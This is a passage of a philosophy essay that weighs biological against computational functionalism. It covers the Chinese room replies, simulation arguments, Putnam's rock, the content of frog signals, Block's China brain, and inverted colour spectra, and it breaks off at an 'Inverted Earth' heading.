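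The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if running the program produced any understanding, the man running it would have that understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a "virtual mind" reply that denies this assumption. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast. The replies will not give Searle's height or his breakfast, since his memories and opinions have no influence on them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that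 nobody understands them. This seems an adequate answer to the thought experiment. It doesn't show that the program produces understanding, but it removes the thought experiment's grounds for concluding that it doesn't.

A more recent criticism is that the room could not do what Searle says it does. In *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026) argue that unrestricted conversation depends on more than rules for symbols, because speakers refer to the time, their surroundings and what they are doing together. If the room has access to such things, it may gain some meaning from them, but without access it will probably fail the test. Loginov and colleagues apply the same dilemma to an updated room that works like a large language model, and conclude that these thought experiments show at most that shuffling symbols in extreme isolation isn't enough for understanding.

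### Adding a body or a brain

The robot reply tries to end the isolation by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for. Searle first points out that anyone who says this has conceded that thinking is not only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. He doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out move the legs, so to him the camera's input is just more symbols to process.

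The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program does not by itself give a system beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended the robot reply because he thought a little man in the robot's head was the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, which doesn't mean that every link would be wrong. Fodor's difficulty was that nobody could say what the right link was.

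Supporters of the brain-simulator reply propose a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle finds this a strange proposal from people who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He replaces the computer with a man operating water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and leave out the causal powers by which neurons produce understanding. This example is less persuasive than the Chinese room, because the man in the room could tell us that he understood nothing, while for the pipes we have only the intuition that plumbing cannot understand.

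Searle allowed that other chemistries might have the necessary causal powers, much as something other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. But he also wrote that in functionalism, as in the view he was attacking, "what matters are programs". This is false of biological functionalism. Someone who thinks that a mind depends on metabolism or the chemistry of synapses has not claimed that form is enough for content. Searle's argument therefore does not apply to biological functionalism as it stands, although its defenders still have to say where content comes from.

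### What selection adds to form

Philosophers who explain content by selected-effect functions accept that form isn't enough for content, and they answer the objection by adding a history of selection. Millikan, for example, says that the frog's visual signal is about food because the mechanism that uses the signal to aim the tongue was selected for getting food into the frog.

On this explanation, the signal's meaning doesn't depend on its form. A nerve impulse with a different pattern would have meant the same thing if it had played the same part in feeding the frog's ancestors. The meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter either. Nobody programs frogs or reads their nerve signals, so Searle's objection that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it doesn't apply here.

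We can test this answer by changing the Chinese room example. Imagine a species of frog that has evolved with a tiny clerk in each frog's head. The clerk has a rulebook but has never heard of insects. When something moves in front of the frog, the eye sends him a card with a squiggle on it. He looks up the squiggle and pulls the lever the rulebook specifies, and the tongue shoots out. Frogs with better rulebooks have left more offspring.

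Searle could say, as he did about the robot, that the clerk is only manipulating symbols. That is true, but on Millikan's theory the card is about food because earlier cards of the same kind helped to feed frogs. The theory doesn't attribute thoughts about food to the clerk, whose ignorance matters no more than a neuron's would. Loginov and colleagues make a similar point with a demon who replaces the neurotransmitters in a Chinese speaker's brain and carries every signal himself. The speaker still understands Chinese, even if the demon doesn't.

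Searle also could not answer by having the clerk memorize the system, because that answer works only if everything in the system is then inside the clerk. Memorizing the rules would not put the frog's stomach or its ancestors inside him, and on Millikan's theory the card's meaning depends on them.

The same reply fails against organismic functionalism. Suppose the man in the room receives cards that report a patient's blood sugar, and his rules tell him when to open a valve that releases insulin into the patient's blood. He regulates the patient's blood sugar even if he doesn't know what the cards or the valve are for. If he memorized the rules and left the room, he would no longer regulate it, because regulation requires an effect on the blood that knowing the rules does not produce.

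These are real differences from the original case, but computational functionalists can use most of them. The virtual-mind reply deals with the ignorant clerk. A defender of the robot reply can say that no one memorizes the world outside the robot either. She then has to accept that content comes from computation together with suitable causal connections or a suitable history, not from a program alone, but she can still hold that computation is enough for experience. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, separate a requirement that representations have the right causal history from the question of what it takes to carry out a computation. They also think that some conventional AI systems can satisfy most or all of the main theories of mental representation. If they are right, requiring a history does not by itself favour living things.

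Biological functionalists can explain content more naturally than someone who relies on programs alone, but they do no better than computational functionalists on the harder question of conscious understanding. As Loginov and colleagues explain, by "understanding" Searle meant a conscious grasp of meaning, not merely an ability to use symbols correctly. A history of selection may make the frog's signal mean food without making the frog aware of anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world could lack the feeling of understanding, and one could say the same about the system that regulates the patient's blood sugar.

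### A storm in a computer

Searle had another argument that doesn't depend on the Chinese room. A computer simulation of a storm gets no one wet, a simulation of a fire burns nothing down, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk. He concluded that we have no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

Some simulations do produce what they simulate. If a program simulates an old mechanical adding machine and someone enters 2 and 2, it displays 4, and it has thereby added them. To see why adding differs from raining, consider what an accurate simulation preserves. Let N(s) be the state that follows state s in the original process, let m translate states of the original into states of the computer, and let M be one step of the simulation. The simulation is accurate if, for every relevant state s,

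m(N(s)) = M(m(s))

The equation means that letting the original take a step and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then letting the computer take a step. It requires the translation to preserve only the pattern in which states follow one another, not what the original states are made of or what else they can do.

A simulation therefore reproduces a process when that pattern is all there is to being a process of that kind. Adding meets this condition because it is medium-independent and only takes a system from representations of two numbers to a representation of their sum. Digestion doesn't, because enzymes have to break starch into sugar, which then passes through the gut wall into the blood. In a simulation of digestion, a number labelled "starch" falls while another labelled "sugar" rises. Even if the numbers are exactly right, no starch is broken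 down and no sugar enters the blood.

Chandaria and colleagues restate this in terms of levels of description. A simulation keeps the algorithm and discards the physical detail, so it preserves only what depends on the algorithm alone. This is why digital currency is real currency but a simulated tikka masala is not a tikka masala. If consciousness depends only on the algorithm, simulating a mind is enough to produce one, as with a calculator. If it also depends on lower-level physical detail, a simulated mind is not a mind, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument takes for granted which of these is true.

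They are right about the analogy with storms, but Searle also had an argument for classing minds with storms. People think computers have a special relation to minds because both process information. Searle replies that "processing information" is ambiguous. If it requires understanding what the information means, a computer running a program has not been shown to do it. If it only requires turning inputs into outputs that someone can interpret, stomachs and hurricanes do it too. A computational functionalist can answer that there is a notion between these two. On Piccinini's account of computation, a calculator manipulates digits according to a rule and a stomach does not, although neither understands anything. This answers the objection that everything computes, but it gives no positive reason to think that minds are more like calculation than like digestion.

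The biological view does not explain every case the way Searle's examples suggest. A program that models the heart's natural pacemaker circulates no blood when it runs on a laptop, but the same program may keep a real heart beating if its output is connected to electrodes in a patient's chest. Many bodily functions similarly involve working out what correction is needed, which a computer can do, and making it, which has to happen in a body. Organismic functionalists can therefore say that a regulator in a purely simulated body regulates nothing, but they cannot say this of every regulator that runs on a digital computer.

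Fine-grained functionalists face a similar question about continuous processes in the brain. Dung and Kersten cite a proof by Lee Rubel (1989) that a digital algorithm can approximate the output of a general-purpose analogue computer as closely as one likes. They infer that even if consciousness required analogue computation, digital computers could still be conscious. This follows only if the continuous process matters solely for its output. If experience depends on the process being continuous, approximating its output is not enough. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two possibilities in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, their classification of objections to digital consciousness. They add that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can compute, but nobody has shown that brains solve such equations, or that consciousness would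 depend on it if they did.

So the comparison with storms clarifies what the two views disagree about, but gives an undecided reader no reason to choose the biological one. Biological functionalists can agree with Searle that simulating a mind does not produce one because they already think minds resemble digestion, and computational functionalists can reject the comparison because they already think minds resemble adding.

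### Does a rock run every program?

If being conscious means running a certain program, there must be a fact about which things run it. Putnam, who did much to introduce computational functionalism, later argued that there is no interesting fact of this kind, because every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple type.

In a small example of the construction, an automaton has two states, A and B, and switches between them at every step. Starting in A, it goes through A, B, A, B. A rock slowly warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute, so over four minutes it passes through four states, p₁ to p₄. We can define the rock's "state A" as being in p₁ or p₃, and its "state B" as being in p₂ or p₄.

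| Minute | Physical state of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | A |
| 2 | p₂ | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A |
| 4 | p₄ | B |

Each time the rock is in A it goes into B, and each time it is in B it goes into A. These changes are also causal, since each physical state of the rock and its surroundings causes the next. By this standard the rock has run the program. The same method works for longer runs and larger automata if we join enough of the rock's physical states with "or", as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same condition.

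Putnam's example has no inputs or outputs. He recognized that a real mind's inputs and outputs would restrict the choice of labels, because a rock doesn't answer questions. He thought the result was still damaging, because if anything with the right inputs and outputs has whatever inner states we like, functionalism is no better than behaviourism, which it was supposed to replace.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs his reasoning, which begins with the premise that whatever many things can realize, everything can realize. The premise is false of functions in general, since many devices can lift a valve but a rock cannot. It has some plausibility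 for computation because computation is medium-independent. Searle thought the point about the wall went deeper than his Chinese room argument, which was meant to show that form does not determine meaning. He now argued, in The New York Review of Books, that physics does not determine form either. He thought a molecule's movement counts as a symbol only if someone treats it as one.

### What else an implementation needs

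David Chalmers and others reply that matching a single run is not enough. To carry out a computation, a system must also be one that would have gone through the right states if things had been different. Campero and colleagues give the example of a device that did one thing we can read as 3 × 3 = 9. It multiplies only if it is set up to give the right answers for other numbers too.

The rock fails this test. Suppose the two-state automaton takes an input at each step, changing state when the input is 1 and staying in the same state when it is 0. We can label the rock's warming as a run in which every input was 1. If the second input had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in B, but nothing about the rock makes it true that the rock would have stayed in a B-state. And if a cloud had passed over in the second minute, p₂ might have led to a state that has no label.

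Putnam's defenders can reply that someone who may join physical states in any way she likes can include states the object never enters, and with enough ingenuity can make some of the counterfactuals true as well. Chalmers showed in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that an object needs only a reliable clock and a dial to satisfy the counterfactuals for any automaton without inputs. He concluded that simple automata are the wrong model for a mind. A better model has states with many parts, each of which corresponds to a separate part of the physical system and changes in a way that depends on the others. If a model has n parts with two possible values each, the physical system must be disposed to respond correctly to all 2ⁿ combinations. An object that met this requirement for a model the size of a brain would have a brain's causal organization, and it would no longer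 be absurd to say that it had a mind.

Dung and Kersten think that a causal mapping of this kind is necessary for computation but not sufficient, because weather systems and lungs would then count as computers, and because the mapping doesn't explain what computers do in terms of what they compute. They prefer Piccinini's mechanistic account, which rules out lungs because what lungs do is not medium-independent. It also rules out rocks and walls, because a computing mechanism has a function and can therefore malfunction, whereas a rock that warms up more slowly than expected has not malfunctioned.

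The account excludes rocks without excluding laptops, which any theory of computation should count as computers. Dung and Kersten stress this because the philosopher Derek Shiller has proposed much stricter conditions, which conventional computers would fail. One of Shiller's examples is a vast brain whose neurons fire in apparently random patterns. A spreadsheet gives rules for reinterpreting the firings so that they match the activity of a human brain, but the rules have no effect on the neurons. It seems wrong to conclude from the spreadsheet that this brain is conscious, and Shiller wants a theory of implementation that explains why.

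Dung and Kersten reply with a dilemma. If Shiller's conditions apply to all computation, then laptops do not compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they look arbitrary, because someone who thinks that computation is enough for consciousness has no reason to hold these computations to a special standard. Anyone who still feels that something is missing should say openly that computation isn't enough. Biological functionalists therefore cannot use the rock as evidence for their view. Modest conditions on computing can exclude it, so they need another argument for requiring metabolism or neural chemistry.

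Campero and colleagues report an objection to explaining computation by what would have happened in other circumstances, which is that experience seems to depend only on what the brain is actually doing. Anaesthetics presumably work by preventing activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. Biological functionalists face the same problem. Even on a day when it never gets cold, a body regulates its temperature only if it would have warmed itself in response to cold. If functions are selected effects, they depend on what happened to an organism's ancestors, which is also not something the brain is doing now.

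### What is the frog looking for?

Biological functions seem less vulnerable to relabelling than computations. Calling the rock's first state "starch" and its second state "sugar" doesn't put any sugar in the rock. Functions such as digestion or releasing a hormone include a particular physical result, so no choice of labels can make a rock perform them. This is an advantage of the organismic and fine-grained versions, but a small one, since computational functionalists now have their own ways of excluding the rock.

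It is harder to show that there is an objective fact about what an organism's states represent. The frog's signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved past them were usually flies, and flies were food, so all three descriptions fit the history of selection. Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that when several descriptions fit a history of selection equally well, that history does not determine which is correct. Someone who knew everything about how frogs had fed and bred would still have to decide how to describe what they were snapping at.

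Sober's distinction between what selection favours and what merely comes along with it helps a little. Snapping helped frogs survive because it got them food, and beetles would have done just as well, so "fly" is more specific than the explanation requires. But the signal could still represent either food, which explains why snapping was useful, or a small dark moving thing, which explains why the eye responded. Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal and chooses food. The philosopher Karen Neander, in "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), looks at what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to and chooses the small dark moving thing.

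On Millikan's view, a frog that swallows a pellet makes a mistake, but on Neander's its eye has worked correctly. Frogs also ignore insects that keep still, and can starve surrounded by dead flies. The frog's visual system is failing to detect what it should if the signal means "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

Computers raise the same difficulty. Campero and colleagues describe an electronic gate whose output is five volts when both inputs are five volts, and zero otherwise. If five volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If zero volts stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. The physical facts about the gate, including how it would respond to other inputs, are the same either way. Rosa Cao has argued that what a state represents depends on how something downstream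 uses it, which resembles Millikan's appeal to the mechanism that aims the tongue. On Piccinini's account, there is still a fact about what the gate does to its digits, whatever they stand for, much as there is a fact about how the frog's eye responds to moving dots, whatever its signal means.

The frog's signal is less open to interpretation than Searle's wall. The dispute is over a few related descriptions of one kind of event, and nobody can use the history of frogs to show that the signal means "rain" or runs a word processor. But computational functionalists can limit the possible readings in the same way, by looking at how the rest of a system uses its states, and they too rely on the notion of function to do so. Dung and Kersten explain that, for Piccinini, a mechanism's function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals. These goals include survival and reproduction, but also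 activities such as doing sums, so a calculator can have a function. If such functions are objective enough to define a mind, they are also objective enough to decide what counts as a computer, and if they aren't, both views have a problem.

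## Does the biological view count too many or too few systems as minds?

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block calls a theory of mind *liberal* if it grants minds to things that have none, and *chauvinist* if it denies minds to beings that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism for looking only at outward responses, and identity theorists of chauvinism for requiring a particular kind of tissue. Block argues that functionalists cannot avoid both faults.

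### A head full of people

In one thought experiment, a body looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs end in a bank of lights, and a set of buttons operates the nerves that lead to the muscles. Small men live in the hollow, and a card on the wall shows a letter that stands for the system's current state. Each man has one simple task. One man, for example, waits until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

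The men carry out a machine table that describes you. It is like the table for the Coke machine, but vastly longer. If mental states are the states in such a table, the system has your pains and itches. Block finds this hard to believe and offers a version of the system that is less obviously impossible. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one of the small men's tasks. Satellites display the current letter, and the radios connect the nation to an artificial body, which it operates for an hour. An hour is long enough, because even something that exists only briefly can be disposed to respond correctly to every possible input.

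A billion people may be far too few to implement the machine table. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated it would take at least 10^30,000,000 people, a crowd so hard to comprehend that intuitions about it carry little weight. The number is this large because a machine table needs a separate entry for every combination of state and input, and a hundred million on-off elements already have about that many combinations.

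If each person does the job of one neuron instead of one entry in the table, the number of people needed falls to about 86 billion. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use this version in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter. They concede that China has too few people, that the process would be too slow and that the citizens would get bored, but they think the case is still intelligible. They conclude that if the nation has no mental states like ours, almost every variety of functionalism is false.

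The intuition that the nation has no experiences may be unreliable, because, as Block admits, a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like a plausible seat of experience either. In our own case we can dismiss the doubt, because we know that we have both brains and experiences. We have no such knowledge about the nation. Its groans are not good evidence of pain, because its designers built it to groan when we would. Block concludes that functionalists need to give an independent reason to believe that the nation feels anything.

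### The economy of Bolivia

A psychofunctionalist can respond by requiring that a system share everything scientific psychology discovers about human beings before it counts as having a mind. Block objects by imagining Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and argue with our scientists. Psychologists then find that human and Martian minds differ as if a designer had made opposite choices throughout, so that one species relies on memory where the other relies on calculation. Denying that the Martians think and enjoy things would be crude chauvinism. Psychologists could try to devise a theory that covers both species, but they would first have to decide which creatures have minds and so belong in it.

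The same trade-off affects inputs and outputs, which a functional definition has to describe in non-mental terms. If it describes them as nerve impulses, no creature without nerves can have a mind. If it describes them as movements of arms and legs, it excludes snakes and any being that might communicate by magnetic fields. A list of every species' inputs and outputs, joined by "or", would not show what all creatures in pain have in common.

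A functionalist could instead identify inputs and outputs only by number. Block then imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and gives its finances the same causal structure as his own mind. He can use any economic quantities he likes, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block treats it as settled that Bolivia's economy could not have a mental life, however much the sheikh manipulated it.

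Block argues that no physical description of outputs will do better. He imagines a person so badly burned that she can communicate only through her brainwaves. She produces a dot in Morse code by thinking an exciting thought and a dash by thinking a dull one, so her brain is part of her output device. Functionalists themselves say that the states that realize minds, including brain states, have no physical description in common. If they are right, and such states can serve as outputs, then the outputs of minds have no common physical description either. Block offers this argument to shift the burden of proof, not as a conclusive refutation.

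Biological functionalists can take up that burden. Words such as "injury" and "nourishment" are non-mental terms that apply to many kinds of physical event. An injury is whatever damages an organism's ability to keep itself going. A burn may injure us, while a Martian may be injured by contact with something we could safely drink. Like "lifting a valve", the description can be realized in many ways but requires a real physical result. It also covers the burned patient, if her message brings a nurse who treats her. A functionalist who only numbers the inputs and outputs cannot give Block this answer.

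The answer depends on what counts as an organism, however. Countries and companies also maintain themselves, replace their members and suffer losses. If Bolivia is an organism, the sheikh need only choose his quantities more carefully, so that events that harm the country function as injuries. Biological functionalists therefore need an account of organisms that excludes economies, includes unfamiliar creatures and doesn't mention minds. They have ruled out most of the sheikh's arbitrary choices, but they face the same trade-off in defining an organism.

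### Who does the nation work for?

Lycan's requirement that the mind's subsystems do their jobs for the organism also gave him an answer to cases like the nation of China, and he added that the organism must be genuinely unified. The citizens pass on messages because their government told them to, and nobody inherited the task from earlier citizens whose messages kept such a body alive. Sober likewise argued that such criticisms lose their force once functionalists adopt the biological sense of "function", though he didn't think this answered every objection to functionalism. According to *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, a post on a philosophy blog, Lycan said years later that he was still happy with his teleological view.

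The condition excludes the nation as Block describes it, but it is hard to reconcile with Lycan's willingness to count robots as minds. Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) argues that every objection to experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in humans. His example is Harry, an android who behaves exactly like a person and whose inner organization parallels ours on different hardware. People built Harry for their own purposes, but Lycan denies that this matters, because someone could also assemble a human body from synthetic cells, and there is little doubt that the resulting person would have experiences.

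But if the intentions of Harry's designers can give his circuits functions, the intentions of Chinese officials can give the citizens functions too. The officials set up the network to realize a mind, and each citizen has a place in it for that reason. Requiring functions to come from natural selection would exclude both the nation and Harry. To count Harry but not the nation as having a mind, Lycan has to rely on the other half of his condition, unity, because Harry's circuits belong to a single body while the citizens have lives of their own.

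Putnam had already tried to exclude systems whose parts have minds. To rule out swarms of bees, he stipulated that nothing can feel pain if it divides into parts that each have the kind of organization needed for feeling pain. Block points out that if having even one such part ruled out pain, pregnant women could not feel pain. He invented another case to test a narrower rule that covers only parts crucial to the organization of the whole.

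Block imagines a distant region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are smaller than electrons. They build ships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate the particles' behaviour, producing substitutes for carbon and oxygen. You settle there, eat the plants and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mainly of ships. Block thinks you would feel pain just as before, because your synapses would work just as they do now.

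Block directed this example at Putnam, but it also limits what Lycan and Sober can say. The pilots have lives and purposes of their own, just as the citizens do, so this cannot be what disqualifies the nation. Natural selection also did not favour the ships for anything they do in your body. Lycan and Sober can reasonably reply that your neurons still have their old functions, whatever they consist of, and that no one needs to look for biological purposes below that level. But they must then explain why having people as parts matters at the level of neurons and not at the level of electrons.

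The philosopher Michael Tye judges that the settler is conscious and the head full of small men is not, and he infers that a system's past matters to experience as well as its present workings. But the two also differ in their present workings. As Block notes, the settler's psychology and neurophysiology are unchanged, while the small men need not reproduce either. Someone who shares both of Tye's judgements could therefore explain them without appealing to the past.

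### Changing the nation

Block's nation has no history of selection, no living body to maintain and no neural chemistry. A modified case, in which the nation has whatever a given version of biological functionalism requires, would test that version better than the original case does.

A history of selection is the easiest biological feature to add to Block's nation. Suppose that many island nations each operate a large animal by radio. Islands whose animals survive grow rich and settle new islands, which copy their radio rules. After thousands of generations, one type of message exists because it made earlier animals guard their injuries, so causing that behavior is now its selected-effect function. If the message also has the rest of pain's role, a selected-effect functionalist has to say that the system is in pain. Yet the citizens do only what Block's citizens might have done. Anyone who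 found it absurd that Block's nation could be in pain has little reason to change their mind because this one has a history of selection.

Putnam's bees raise the same issue with a real case. Natural selection has shaped worker bees, which rarely reproduce, to serve the colony, and they keep its young close to 35 °C by fanning their wings and shivering. The colony as a whole therefore has biological functions. Biological functionalists can still deny that it feels pain by arguing that nothing in the colony plays the rest of pain's role, but any functionalist could make the same argument.

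An organismic functionalist will object that the artificial body in Block's example has no needs. We can meet this objection by giving the nation a living body and letting the citizens control its heartbeat, blood sugar and search for food. The citizens would still differ from neurons because they could survive the body's death. We can remove that difference too by having the body gather all the nation's food and the citizens train their own replacements, so that the parts and the whole sustain each other.

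Seth's argument suggests requiring self-maintenance at every level down to the single cell. This would exclude computers but not the nation, which meets the requirement better than almost any machine could, because its citizens and their cells metabolize and repair themselves. Organismic functionalists must accept that this nation has a mind or say what it still lacks. They might require a continuous boundary, or signals that also do some of the work of staying alive, but they would need a reason to think that experience depends on these things.

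Fine-grained functionalists can dismiss the nation that follows a machine table, because nothing in it corresponds to a neuron. The version with one person for each neuron is harder to dismiss, and Block himself remarks that intuition falters there. That nation resembles us in its psychology, but in its neurology only at a very abstract level. Fine-grained functionalists can object that this resemblance is too abstract, since radio messages can reproduce the order in which cells fire without reproducing the spread of chemicals between them or the electrical fields around them. *China brain*, a blog essay on the thought experiment, makes a similar point about Piccinini's more recent work. If mental roles belong to specific kinds of mechanism, a nation with radios doesn't automatically have the right kind.

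Block considers the objection that the nation would work too slowly, and answers that speed should not matter. We might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only on time-lapse film, and who could understand us only by slowing our films down. This is a good answer to an objection about absolute speed, but a fine-grained functionalist can accept the slow beings and still object to the nation's relative timing. Beings who do everything a thousand times more slowly keep the proportions between their processes, whereas in the nation signals would cross the gap between two "neurons" almost instantly and each citizen would then take seconds to respond.

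If the citizens also reproduced the chemistry, the fields and the timing, their job would be much like that of the pilots in the tiny ships, and Block agrees that the mind survives in the pilots' case. Doubts fade as the imitation becomes more detailed, so the fine-grained version fits these intuitions best. But it may wrongly deny minds to real creatures that lack the same details.

### Octopuses, Martians and robots

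Suppose that in an octopus, a Martian with a different chemistry and a robot, injury causes states that lead to guarding and avoidance. The three versions add different requirements.

| Version | Octopus | Martian with another chemistry | Robot that must keep itself going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effect | Qualifies | Qualifies if its states evolved for this role | Qualifies only if its type evolved, or if design can supply functions |
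| Organismic | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies, unless the theory also demands metabolism |
| Fine-grained | Depends on which neural details matter | Depends on how closely its chemistry does what ours does | Qualifies only if its parts reproduce the relevant dynamics |

Humans and octopuses evolved complex brains separately, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. These differences are no obstacle for a selected-effect functionalist, because states in two lineages can both have the function of protecting injured tissue, just as bird wings and bat wings both have the function of flight although they evolved separately.

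For a fine-grained functionalist, the answer depends on how specifically the theory describes the neural activity that a mind requires. Octopus neurons fire spikes and release many of the same chemicals as ours, but an octopus has no cerebral cortex, so a theory that required the rhythms of the mammalian cortex would exclude it. Godfrey-Smith treats octopuses as likely subjects of experience in *Other Minds* (2016), so he needs a description broad enough to cover them.

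The Martian is a harder case for his view. A fine-grained functionalist accepts in principle that a mind could be made of different materials, but a nervous system that ran on other chemicals in liquid ammonia would probably differ from ours in how fast signals spread and how they combine. If the functionalist allows no such differences, it follows that Martians never feel grief, even if they write novels about it. If the functionalist allows some, they have to specify which ones. They could allow only the differences that don't affect Martian experience, but identifying those would require knowing what Martians experience. The difficulty that Block found in a psychology for all species therefore reappears in neuroscience.

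Defenders of biology disagree about robots. Lycan lists features that might make something alive and observes that a machine could move itself, regulate its own functions and reproduce. He doubts that it could metabolize or consist of protein, but he sees no reason why either should decide whether it has experiences. Organismic functionalists have a reason to care about metabolism, because a living thing stops existing unless it keeps maintaining itself. But the same is true of a robot that has to find its own power and replace its own worn parts, so their reason supports requiring self-maintenance without also requiring metabolism.

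In a comment on Lycan's essay, the philosopher Douglas Long argues that behaviour expresses feelings only when it comes from a creature's own needs. A machine that searches Mars for rocks serves the interests of geologists, and he thinks engineers cannot build a machine whose motives come from its own needs instead of theirs. This is plausible for a Mars rover but less so for the self-repairing robot, because a maker's purposes don't prevent a thing from having needs. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog's hunger still comes from its own need for food.

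Artefacts don't have to be made of metal and silicon. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) counts small "bots" built from frog cells as artificial. He also observes that, on a broad definition of "artificial", no well-known argument aims to rule out consciousness in every future artificial system. All three versions of biological functionalism can count some artefacts as minds, so they are not chauvinist about artefacts as such.

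The organismic version faces a different charge of chauvinism, about human beings. Block imagines surgeons who remove people's brains for cleaning while radio links keep the brains connected to their bodies. An accident destroys one of the bodies. Its brain still receives signals from sense organs but has no muscles to move. We can add that a laboratory keeps the brain alive, so it has no heart or lungs to regulate either. Its owner probably goes on thinking and feeling.

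Sydney Shoemaker suggested to Block that a brain without a body counts as a mind because someone could connect it to a body, without changing its internal structure, and its states would then play their full roles. An organismic functionalist can say the same, but the reasoning could also apply to computers, since a program that has never controlled anything might regulate a body well if someone connected it to one. To count the brain but not the computer, the functionalist needs a further condition, perhaps that the system once regulated a body or that its own cells are alive. The first condition would exclude a brain grown in a laboratory, and the second would exclude a self-maintaining robot.

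Biological functionalists can thus trade one side of Block's dilemma for the other, but they don't escape it. Requiring an evolutionary history excludes both his nation and Harry, while requiring neural detail excludes more elaborate nations but may also exclude the Martian. The organismic version has the best balance. It counts the octopus, the Martian and the robot as minds for the same reason, excludes Block's nation, and provides the non-mental account of inputs and outputs that he asked for, if its defenders can say what an organism is.

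The biological view's most liberal consequence is a mind in the nation that feeds, repairs and depends on a living body. Block's rule is to reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if nobody can explain the absurdity away and there is no good independent reason to believe either the doctrine or the consequence. Organismic functionalists could accept that the nation has a mind if they had independent evidence that experience depends on self-maintenance. That evidence cannot come from our intuitions about the nation, which are no more reliable than our intuitions about grey tissue.

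## Can biological functions be the same while experience differs?

We may doubt that the nation of China could have a mind because it is such an odd candidate for one. Other critics of functionalism compare two people who look and act alike. They argue that the two could have different experiences even if certain facts about them were the same, in which case those facts do not determine experience. The more facts such an argument holds fixed, the more theories it threatens.

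| What the two people share | What is false if their experiences could still differ |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Behaviourism |
| Coarse functional roles, such as "the state that ripe tomatoes cause and that leads people to say 'red'" | Functionalism that uses only coarse roles |
| Detailed biological functions | Biological functionalism |
| Every physical fact | Physicalism, and with it both computational and biological functionalism |

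If a thought experiment describes two people who differ in experience and are stipulated to share only coarse functional roles, biological functionalists can answer it by finding a biological function that differs between them. They can't give this answer if the two people are physically identical, because their biology is then the same.

### Red and green exchanged

John Locke suggested in 1689 that violets might produce in one man's mind the experience that marigolds produce in another's. Both men would call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and neither would ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum* and call the felt qualities that differ *qualia*. Block and Fodor used the idea to argue against functionalism in 1972. Seeing a tomato causes a state that makes people say "red". If that state could feel to one person the way seeing grass feels to another,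 its role would not determine which experience it is.

Some philosophers deny that it makes sense to compare two people's experiences, so Sydney Shoemaker began with a change in one person in "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982). He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the case of a man who says one morning that everything red looks blue to him and everything blue looks red. We would understand this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out the steps from such a case to Locke's:

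1. A man wakes up with his colour experiences inverted.
2. He relearns the colour words and calls tomatoes "red" again, but he remembers that they used to look different.
3. He forgets how things used to look, and now talks and acts just as he would have done with amnesia and no inversion.
4. Someone else has inverted experiences like his from birth.

Daniel Dennett doubts that the inversion survives the relearning and the amnesia. A man who uses colour words without effort but recalls that tomatoes once looked different may be misremembering. After the amnesia nothing seems wrong to him, perhaps because his colour experience is no longer inverted.

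Shoemaker drew a limited conclusion from the case. Ross explains in *Spectrum Inversion* that Shoemaker took functional roles to account for the similarities among colour experiences, such as red being more like orange than like green. An inverted person's experiences have the same pattern of similarities, so the pattern cannot determine which individual experience the person has. Shoemaker identified the individual experience with a neurophysiological property instead. A fine-grained functionalist can agree that the property is neurophysiological and still call it functional, if it matters because of what the neurons do.

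### Inverted Earth

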